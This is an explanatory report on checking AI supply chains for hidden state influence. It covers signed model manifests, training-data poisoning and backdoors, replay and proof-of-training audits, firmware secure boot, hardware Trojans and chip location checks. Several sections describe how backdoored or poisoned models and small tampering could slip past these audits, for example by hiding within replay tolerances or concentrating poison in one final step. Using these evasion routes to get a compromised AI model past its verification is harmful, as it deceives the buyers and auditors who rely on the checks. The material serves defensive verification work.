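Suppose the refund firm downloads its model from a mirror site, where someone has altered a few of the weights. The firm's program confirms that the developer's signature on the manifest is valid. It then hashes the weights file and gets a result that differs from the one in the manifest, so the check fails and the firm deletes the file. The firm doesn't need to know what the alteration did or who made it. A file damaged by accident during the download would also fail the check.

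Now suppose that the mirror serves the developer's files unaltered, but someone inserted documents into the training data six months earlier. The developer trained on them without noticing, hashed the finished weights and signed the manifest. The model passes the check because the signature is genuine and the downloaded files match the ones the developer signed. It would also pass if the developer had inserted the documents itself on a government's orders.

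Something similar happened to ordinary software in 2020, when attackers added malicious code to an update from the American company SolarWinds while the company's systems were building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it to customers, who would have found nothing wrong if they had checked the signature. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can go wrong when signing keys leak, but the attackers didn't need a stolen key.

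### Records of how a file was made

A build record could help investigators with a case like this. It is a signed statement of which system produced a file, from which inputs and when. The in-toto format provides a wrapper containing the file's hash and a claim about the file. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for securing software supply chains, defines what a claim about a build should contain. A draft of the SLSA format has fields for the type of build, the settings, the inputs with their hashes, the identity and version of the build system, and the start and finish times.

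For a model, the inputs would be the datasets, the training code and the base model. If the developer in the example had kept such a record, investigators could identify the dataset files used in the run and compare them with earlier copies. They couldn't find the inserted documents from the hashes alone. An outsider could match a hash to a public dataset, but would need the developer to hand over the files for a private one.

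The record is more reliable if the build system writes and signs it automatically. An engineer who wanted to hide an extra dataset would then have to tamper with that system as well as the training run. CoSAI similarly argues that attackers would have to compromise several parties to hide their involvement. Automatic signing is a good defence against one dishonest employee, but a much weaker one against a government that can compel the whole company, because the company runs the build system and holds its keys.

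### Compressed copies

Signatures have a more mundane weakness. Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the developer signed. Someone, usually not the original developer, has rounded the copy's weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantizing changes the files, so the developer's signature no longer applies to them.

The person who made the copy can sign it, but the signature only identifies them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. To verify that the copy came from the original, a user would have to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

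Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized copies, on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The format has no field for the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, and no model card gave this information. Only 19 model cards stated which release of the conversion program the publisher had used.

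The situation is better than the result of 0 out of 198 makes it look. For 148 of the collections, outsiders could at least obtain the original weights and any calibration data. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four collections with unusually good documentation. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Much of the problem therefore seems to be poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix.

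Making model conversions exactly reproducible is worth the effort because, when honest conversions differ slightly, a verifier has to tolerate small differences that could hide tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation, and a carefully targeted change could escape their statistical test. Even an exact match wouldn't reveal a fault in the original weights, because an honest conversion would reproduce it.

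The refund firm faces the same issue because the supplier's signature doesn't cover the firm's fine-tuned version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each such change requires new hashes and a new signature. It also notes that the time common tools take grows in proportion to the size of the model, which can exceed a terabyte. The firm should verify the supplier's files before fine-tuning, then sign the fine-tuned model and record the supplier's hash as its parent.

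### How complete the public records are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined the documentation of 97,940 models, those with more than 100 downloads among 2.9 million public models. They used a free tool from the security organisation OWASP to build a bill of materials for each model from its public page and score it out of 100.

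The average score was 54.3, which the researchers call moderately complete. This looks too generous, because the lowest score was 46.6 and the highest 68.7. The scoring explains the high floor. Before any penalties, the tool calculates

score = Σ (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × points for the category.

It gives 20 points for basic fields, such as the format's name and version, which every generated file contains. Another 8 points come from metadata that was the same for almost every model. Every model got at least 14 of the 20 points for identification and licensing, and at least 5 of the 10 for links, mostly because any page on Hugging Face has a name and a web address. Even the worst-documented model therefore had about 47 points before penalties. The 30 points for model-card information are a better guide, and models earned only a fifth of them on average.

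The counts for individual fields are more useful to an auditor:

| Information in the generated file | Share of 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0.00% |

About three in five models had no dataset listed in their files. Publishers supplied the names that were listed, and nobody checked that the models had trained on those datasets. The published counts don't cover the base model field, which matters most for lineage. Datasets were listed for 65% of models with a link to a research paper and 35% of the rest, so academic habits may improve documentation more than the format does.

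The zeros are less believable. At least one of nearly 98,000 model pages probably states an intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the tool may affect which fields appear. Several of the empty fields, such as the one for a system's autonomy, have names from SPDX's AI profile, although the tool writes CycloneDX files. The tool may be unable to locate that information. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a buyer could extract automatically than of what developers have written.

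Signatures were very rare on Hugging Face when researchers last measured them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted 2.02 million changes to models in 2023. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of them, and only 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 changes. The researchers couldn't establish why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, publishers signed 97.1% of files, but only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. Requiring signatures evidently gets publishers to sign without ensuring that they manage their keys well.

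Those figures predate the OpenSSF format, so they don't measure current practice. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has used the format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's model site Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Signature checking has made less progress. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto clusters of servers, reports that companies still have to enforce signature checks by hand. An unchecked signature gives no protection, although investigators can still use it after an incident.

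### Legal duties to document

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. BSI (2024) explained, shortly before the law's adoption, that manufacturers don't have to publish these lists but must give them to the market surveillance authority on request. A regulator could therefore use a list to investigate a product, but a customer such as the refund firm would have to negotiate for a copy.

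Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Open-weight developers must publish a summary too, although the Act exempts many of them from other paperwork. An auditor could use a summary to decide which public archives to search for state media. But a summary describes collections of data, so an accurate description of a web crawl could fail to reveal 250 inserted documents.

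The law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7's voluntary list could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act. In the United States, a January 2026 memorandum from the White House budget office allows but does not oblige federal agencies to write contracts that require a software bill of materials on request, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

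The gap named in that title affects all of these rules. CISA states that a signature on a list shows where the list came from and that nobody has altered it. It treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters outside its guidance, and suggests scanning the finished program for components that the list omits. An auditor can compare model weights to look for an undeclared base model, but no comparable scan can list the datasets used in training.

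### What a false declaration costs

CoSAI proposes that buyers treat each signed statement as a claim by a named party. The buyer decides whether to trust that party and then checks the signature. If the claim later proves false, the buyer stops trusting whoever made it. Supporters of signing don't claim that it makes people honest, but a company can't easily deny a statement signed with its own key, so the buyer can tell who made the false claim.

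Bills of materials seem worth keeping even though they can be wrong, because they could help companies respond faster when a model turns out to be compromised. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular open-weight model. Companies with a bill of materials could search it for the model's name and hash within minutes, find the derivatives they use, and start replacing them. Companies without one would have to question each vendor and compare weights model by model. Replacing an embedded model can be slow, as DoorDash told the House committees, so finding the affected products quickly would matter. Signed records could also narrow down when a fault entered, if one release has it and the previous one doesn't.

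A developer that signs a poisoned model confirms that the model is its own, which would do little to help the developer in court if it had been careless with its data. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

Accountability works less well against a state than against a careless supplier. A signature identifies the company or account that signed, but not an official who gave the company a secret order. A company under such an order may choose to risk its customers' trust later rather than disobey its government now. Customers can punish a false claim only after someone discovers it. If a developer leaves a dataset out of its declaration, exposing the omission would take a leak, an inspection or a way to check the declared data against the training run.

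## Proving that a training run used the declared data

A buyer may have a model's weights and a signed list of its training data but no evidence that the weights were trained on that data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call such evidence a "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A good method would almost always pass an honest developer and fail one who declares the wrong dataset, even if that developer has a lot of computing power to forge the records. All the methods below need the developer's cooperation, because nobody can reconstruct a training run from the weights alone.

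### Repeating the whole run

The simplest check is to train the model again. The developer records the code, the settings, the random seeds that fix the program's random choices, and the data in the order the program read it. The auditor repeats every step and compares the final weights with the delivered ones. This takes as much computing power as the original run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government checking every developer this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

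The results would usually differ slightly even if the developer were honest, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An accelerator splits a long sum among many parallel units. According to *DASH* (2026), a paper on reproducible training, it may combine their partial results in whatever order the units finish, so the total can vary between runs on the same chip. Different chips also divide the work differently. These differences can grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

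An auditor who can't expect an exact match has to decide how close is close enough.

### Replaying parts of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a check that requires less computing. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, and records the settings and data used between each pair. The auditor picks a few of these segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The method was designed to settle who had trained a model, so it only had to stop cheats who did less computing than real training requires, but a developer working for a government might be willing to do more.

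To compare the two results, the auditor calculates

error = distance between the replayed and recorded weights ÷ average distance the weights moved during the segment,

where the average is over the replay and the original. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance based on how much honest runs differ.

An auditor who sets a tolerance must accept any change within it, including a deliberate one. If honest replays differ by up to 1%, for example, an alteration of that size must also pass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could insert a backdoor through changes this small. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) add in *ReplayAudit* that a dishonest developer could accumulate small shifts over a run. Tightening the tolerance would make the auditor reject some honest developers.

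Choi and colleagues added two checks. The first works because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, an advantage that fades as training continues. The auditor takes 1% of the documents and tests whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on those from the segment just before it. Invented checkpoints and records that splice two runs together fail this test.

The second check fixes the order of the data. The developer must compute a random seed from hashes of all the documents and use it to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. Changing one character in any document changes the whole order. This makes it impractical to train a model first and then search for an innocent dataset that would have produced the same weights.

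These checks take about 1.3% as much computation as training, excluding replays. The main experiment divided the training run of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 124 million weights, into 18 segments, so replaying one segment would have added 5.6%. The largest model on which Choi and colleagues tried the memorisation test had 1 billion weights. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, weights and code. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance.

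The method is weakest against undeclared data, which matters most for hidden state influence. The memorisation test can't find such data because the auditor doesn't have the documents to test. Large additions can still be detected. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment's data, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and a replay confirmed the discrepancy. But they concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

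### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments are false and the auditor replays k of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being an honest segment, so

P(at least one false segment caught) = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching one with 22 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |
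| 0.1% | 2% | 2,302 |

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one false segment, an auditor must check roughly 2.3 ÷ f segments, where f is the fraction that are false. This formula assumes a run so long that picking the same segment twice hardly matters. In a short run with one false segment, the chance of finding it equals the share of segments checked. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor would have to check 180 of 200 steps to have a 90% chance of finding a single false one. Longer segments don't reduce the work, because each takes longer to replay and the auditor still has to repeat 90% of the training.

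A backdoor may need only a few hundred documents, so f can be tiny. If a developer hid 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the developer put them all in one step, the chance would be 1%. A backdoor learned in one step might not survive the rest of training, but the developer could make that step the last. An auditor should therefore always replay the final steps as well as a random sample.

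The developer also must not know in advance which steps the auditor will pick. In Xia and colleagues' system, the developer first commits to a hash of the record for every step, and the auditor then picks steps at random.

The auditor can try to target suspicious steps instead of sampling at random. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how sharply the model's reported error changed and how far its weights moved, then concentrate most of the checks on the top 15%. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 200 steps, five of which broke the agreed procedure. When the false steps used four times the agreed learning rate, 19 checks gave a 90% chance of picking at least one, compared with 74 under random sampling. When the developer skipped updates instead, two of the three runs needed 92 checks, more than random sampling would have needed.

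The researchers worked out these numbers knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The developer also writes the reports that determine the ranking, and could smooth them. Poisoned data appeared only in the simulations, so the savings are not good evidence about hidden documents.

### Making replay exact

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that can remove the need for a tolerance. The developer trains at higher precision than necessary and shares its rounding decisions, so that the auditor's chip can round the same way. The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million weights.

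In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every addition in a full pretraining run. They released the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, along with the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and compare the hashes. An exact match rules out even a small hidden change in that step.

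Gensyn says its system takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training, not counting the time spent computing hashes. With hashing turned on, the same cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1.136 million for the ordinary software, making it 6.7 times slower.

Newer work suggests that the overhead of exactly reproducible training will fall. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training in a low-precision number format that gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips and is often faster than conventional 16-bit training. Repeating a run exactly is even easier on matching hardware. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, although their recording system slowed training of the 7-billion-weight models by 13% to 50%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek has already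 made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. A large developer could therefore support exact replay if it were willing to share its data.

Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared. This is too strong, because a hash is only the developer's own statement until someone has replayed the steps behind it. They hope many volunteers will each check a few steps, but together the volunteers would have to repeat the whole run to cover it. If they repeat only 1%, the sampling arithmetic still applies.

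*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checking onto the developer's own machines. A separate program takes a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random 1% of the steps during training. The buyer then needs to check only the resulting certificate. Training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer.

In their tests, the program caught harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time. But the researchers spread that data evenly over the run, which makes it easiest for random checks to catch. The buyer must also trust that the developer can't tamper with the program, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. That is a strong assumption about a company acting under government orders, though training inside attested hardware could make it more reasonable.

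### Checking each step for a backdoor

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, which is meant to catch a backdoor as someone inserts it. The method targets an insider who trains on a poisoned batch of examples but reports a clean one. After each step, the trainer gives the auditor the old and new weights, the settings and the reported batch. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layers of the model, then compares those layers with the trainer's.

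This shortcut works for a single step because the update to the last layers depends on how the old model processes the batch, and the trainer and the auditor both have the old model. If the trainer takes several steps before reporting, the early layers change in the trainer's copy but not in the auditor's. The comparison then becomes less reliable, as tests with up to four steps showed.

Repeating a step this way was up to three times faster than training, so checking every step would take at least a third as long as the training itself. The method assumes that both sides use identical hardware, and even then it must allow for some difference between their results. The researchers tested it only on fine-tuning, with four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In three of the models, checking the last layer alone revealed the poisoned data when it made up 10% of a batch. In the fourth, it had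 to make up about 50%, but checking a few more layers improved detection.

Ten per cent of a batch is far more than the tiny share of poison that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining. Seddik and colleagues did not test a share that small, and the difference it makes might fall within the tolerance. The method therefore looks more useful for supervising a fine-tuning team than for checking a pretraining run.

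### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replay usually requires developers to show an auditor their data, which many would refuse. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. The developer first publishes commitments, which work like hashes, to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. The developer then generates a proof that the agreed training program, run on the committed data, turns the starting weights into the final ones. The auditor checks this proof without repeating any of the training.

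In simplified form, the software rewrites the whole computation as equations between polynomials, and the auditor tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the auditor picks from p possible points, a false computation therefore passes with probability at most

d ÷ p.

With a degree of one million and 2⁶¹ possible points, the chance that a false proof passes the check is less than one in a trillion. A single false step anywhere in the run breaks the equations, so a dishonest developer gains nothing by falsifying only a few steps.

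The difficulty is how long the proof takes to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that rate, proofs for OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years, and OPEN-1B is a much larger model. *zkDL* (2023) describes a faster system. Liu and Sharma say it needs less than a second per update for 10 million weights, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical.

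Liang and colleagues report a more impressive figure for their own system, 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, but that system proves a different claim. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the proof shows how well the model predicts them. This gives no evidence about the training data, and a model with a backdoor could pass unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger.

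Researchers disagree about how soon full proofs will be usable. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but Liu and Sharma describe the paper's proposal as a sketch that needs dedicated hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, to use if they mature.

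Rounding is a problem here too, because these proofs use whole numbers and must approximate ordinary training arithmetic. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) holds only within tolerances for that approximation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proofs also don't hide the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

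Secrecy also prevents the buyer from searching the dataset for state media. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which auditors request a calculation on the committed data and a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents came from a list of state outlets, though the count would miss copies on other sites.

### True records of bad data

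Suppose a ministry orders a developer to add 10,000 articles to its training data. The developer lists the articles, trains on them and keeps perfect records. Every method described here should accept the run, because the declared data produced the model. Xia and colleagues exclude declared but harmful data from their audit for this reason.

Donaghy and colleagues likewise accept that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but they write that it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". However, the audit only makes the auditor certain which documents the model trained on. Finding out what the model learned from them requires the behavioural tests and scans that an auditor would need anyway.

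The proofs also cover only the finished dataset. If officials had the developer remove documents before training, the remaining data would still match the weights. An auditor could detect the deletions only if the developer also committed to the original crawl and let the auditor rerun the filter. Similarly, a proof of fine-tuning doesn't check the starting weights, so it would miss any backdoor already in them.

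Even so, if a proof covered the whole run, a developer would have to either leave out the ministry's articles or put them in a dataset that an auditor might search. The refund firm can most easily check its own run. If it fine-tuned the agent with exact replay and repeated every step on a second provider's machines, it could rule out that the first cloud operator altered the weights during fine-tuning. The slow refunds could still come from the supplier's pretraining or any unfair pattern in the old tickets.

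## Checking accelerator chips and firmware for hidden functions

If the refund firm repeats its fine-tuning on a second provider's machines, both providers may well use the same type of Nvidia chip. A hidden function in that chip could affect both runs in the same way. A function that only copied data, or waited for a shutdown command, would not change the results. Auditors have to examine the hardware and firmware to look for such functions. Existing checks can show that a device runs code its maker approved and, for older chips, that a factory built the circuits the designer ordered. They provide much less evidence about whether the maker itself added a hidden function.

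### The computers inside an AI server

A server contains many small computers besides its main processor. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, a page from an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, lists accelerators, network controllers and storage devices among the parts that typically run their own updatable code. An auditor looking for state influence would probably start with these:

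| Part | What its firmware does | What control of it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Starts the chip, manages its power and memory, and distributes work to its arithmetic units | Reading or changing the weights and prompts in the chip's memory, or stopping the chip |
| Network card | Moves data between servers, often directly into and out of their memory | Copying, altering or blocking that data |
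| Management controller | Lets administrators start, repair and update the server remotely, even when the main processor is off | Replacing other firmware, loading different software or shutting the server down |

Encrypting traffic limits what a compromised network card can reveal, but it helps less against a compromised accelerator, which must decrypt the data before processing it.

Slanting a chatbot's answers through firmware would be difficult because an accelerator multiplies large tables of numbers, with no labels to show which ones represent a sentence about, say, Taiwan. The attacker would need to know which model the chip was running and where its weights were in memory, and might have to start again when the customer changed models. Stealing data or shutting a chip down requires much less knowledge of the model, which may be why public disputes about chips are mostly about tracking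 and shutdown.

### Secure boot

Secure boot is meant to stop a device from running firmware that its maker did not approve. It usually works like this:

1. When the device gets power, it runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip.
2. That program reads the next piece of firmware and checks the maker's digital signature against a key that is also fixed in the chip.
3. If the signature is valid, the new piece runs and checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system starts.
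4. If a check fails, the device stops or loads an older copy that it can verify.

Each piece of firmware has to satisfy two conditions:

signature valid for H(firmware), and version number ≥ lowest version allowed,

where H is the hash formula. The second condition matters because a maker's old releases still have valid signatures. Without it, an attacker could reinstall an old release and exploit a flaw that the maker had since fixed.

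Secure boot defends well against someone who intercepts a server in transit, or a data-centre employee who tries to replace its firmware, because neither has the maker's key. It fails if someone steals the key or finds a mistake in the program that checks signatures. As with a signed model, a valid signature is no evidence of what the firmware does.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

No earlier program exists to check the one that runs first. That program and the circuits around it form the root of trust, which auditors have to assume is correct because every later check depends on it. In most chips, the design of the root of trust is a trade secret.

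Caliptra is an attempt to open this part to inspection. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it as a shared design for a small security block that companies can build into their own processors and accelerators. The block verifies its own firmware and records a hash of other firmware as the chip starts. Anyone can read the block's circuit description and firmware source code. The security company NCC Group audited all three layers of that firmware, from the permanent start-up program to the code that runs during normal use, and published its report.

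Publishing the design lets outsiders find mistakes, but it does not show that the chip in a particular server matches the design. The company also decides how much of the chip's other firmware to publish. Caliptra can record exactly which version of an accelerator's firmware is running even if the source code is secret.

### Independent firmware reviews

Someone outside the company therefore has to read the closed code. According to Microsoft, data-centre companies used to obtain assurances about components only for their own use, so smaller buyers did not benefit. In 2023, Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project to set up a shared programme called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE). An approved reviewer examines a device's firmware and signs a statement of its findings that other buyers can also use.

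*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a SAFE review has no pass or fail result. The programme guarantees only that the reviewer followed a common method, so a buyer has to read the findings. Firmware also changes after a device goes on sale, and Converge Digest's *OCP launches Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program* says the programme aims to review updates continuously. This matters for hidden influence because a government could wait until a device had a good reputation before ordering a change to it.

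SAFE reviewers look for vulnerabilities and don't have to decide whether someone put them there on purpose. This makes the review more useful against a disguised backdoor, since a reviewer who finds a way past a password check will report it either way. But a dishonest maker could show the reviewer clean source code and ship something else. To rule this out, the reviewer would have to build the firmware from that source and confirm that its hash matches that of the version customers install.

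NCC Group helped write SAFE's testing methods and is also one of its approved reviewers. This overlap is common in a specialised field and doesn't make the reviews wrong. But a Chinese buyer of American chips, or an American buyer of Chinese chips, might reasonably want a second review from a company that does not depend on customers in the chipmaker's country.

### Comparing a chip with its design

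Firmware checks assume that the chip's circuits are the ones its designer intended. Companies such as Nvidia send their designs to a separate manufacturer, where someone could add or replace circuits. Researchers call such a malicious change a hardware Trojan. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes by comparing photographs of a finished chip with its design files. In slides about the study, they give a kill switch and leaking information as examples of what a Trojan might do.

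The researchers used chips from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips. One team made small changes to the design files. This creates the same mismatch between files and chips as when a factory alters a chip, without the cost of manufacturing altered chips. The other team photographed the chips from the back with an electron microscope, joined the overlapping images and compared them with the files. This team checked the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that carry out logical operations.

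The researchers found every change in the three older chip generations, according to Electronics For You. They also flagged 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000. At 28 nanometres they missed some of the changes, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, and a single impurity could block the view of a whole row of cells. The researchers thought a clean room and machine learning could improve the results.

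This is encouraging for the older chips that still control a lot of equipment, possibly including some parts of an AI server, but current accelerators are far more advanced. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that shares its basic design with the H20, has 80 billion transistors and uses a process that its manufacturer markets as 4 nanometres. If an accelerator had a billion standard cells and the error rate stayed at one in 3,000, inspectors would have more than 300,000 false alarms to examine. The rate would probably be worse, because the study already had difficulty at 28 nanometres.

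Imaging time is another obstacle. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021) reports that imaging a 130-nanometre chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres takes from minutes to about 31 days, depending on the microscope's settings. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, about 360 times as large, so one microscope at the slowest settings would need roughly 30 years to image it. Faster settings would cut this to less than a day, but they produce coarser images, and an accelerator's tiny circuits need finer ones. A laboratory could also shorten the time by using several microscopes at once.

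All About Circuits notes that the comparison requires qualified experts and advanced equipment. It also requires the design files, which chip companies guard closely. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* assumes that the original design is trustworthy and that the danger comes from manufacturing or transport. Nvidia could therefore use the method to check its manufacturer, but a customer could not use it to detect a hidden function that Nvidia designed, even with the files, because the function would appear in both the chip and the files.

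The Florida method compares a suspect chip with one the inspectors trust, so it doesn't need the design files. But if the factory altered every chip, the trusted one will have the same Trojan. If the factory altered only a few, it would be hard to catch because inspectors can examine only a sample. They have to thin each chip before photographing it, which normally leaves it unusable. If ten chips in a shipment of 10,000 are altered and inspectors examine 20 at random, their chance of picking an altered one is about 2%.

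### The H20 dispute

The best-known accusation against an AI chip arose partly from American proposals to control exported chips. In spring 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who had designed chips, wanted rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. Foster said that Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. On 15 May, Reuters (2025) reported that eight members of the House had introduced the Chip Security Act, which aimed to stop smuggling to China by requiring makers of AI chips to include location verification before exporting them.

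On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited the American calls for tracking, and unnamed American experts who had said Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) gives a stronger version, in which the regulator said these technologies were built into the H20.

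Xinhua's account doesn't mention any test of an H20. A technology can be mature without being in a particular chip, so the experts' remark is weak evidence that the H20 contains it, even if the regulator reported the remark correctly.

Nvidia replied the next day that its products have no backdoors allowing remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). It then published a longer post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing, because it also argued against American proposals for built-in kill switches. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. Researchers found flaws in the chip that others could exploit.

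The argument that backdoors are dangerous is convincing and gives Nvidia a reason not to build one, but it doesn't show that the company hasn't. The post praises independent validation but reports no results from any. Neither side supported its claim with technical evidence. Both had commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and Beijing wanted to develop Chinese ones.

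Beijing's later decisions offer slight evidence about whether the regulator found a backdoor in the H20. In August, Beijing discouraged companies from using the chip, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In January 2026, it allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, the Washington Examiner reported, citing Reuters. Approving a closely related chip would be strange if the regulator had found a backdoor in the H20, though it might still have accepted the risk for commercial use because Chinese companies needed the computing power.

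### How location checks work

The Chip Security Act would not require any single technology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular inspections of the customer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and "ping-based" checks. Only the ping-based checks need special software or firmware.

In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most

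distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. If it takes 30 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, even close to the server if the network is congested. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside mainland China, but not that it is inside. Even a fast answer doesn't show where the chip is if someone has stolen its key.

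*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University), reaches a compatible conclusion, that the most robust feasible option is a central ping-based system with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would help if a chipmaker preferred not to find smuggled chips, but it would not reassure a foreign customer worried about the US government.

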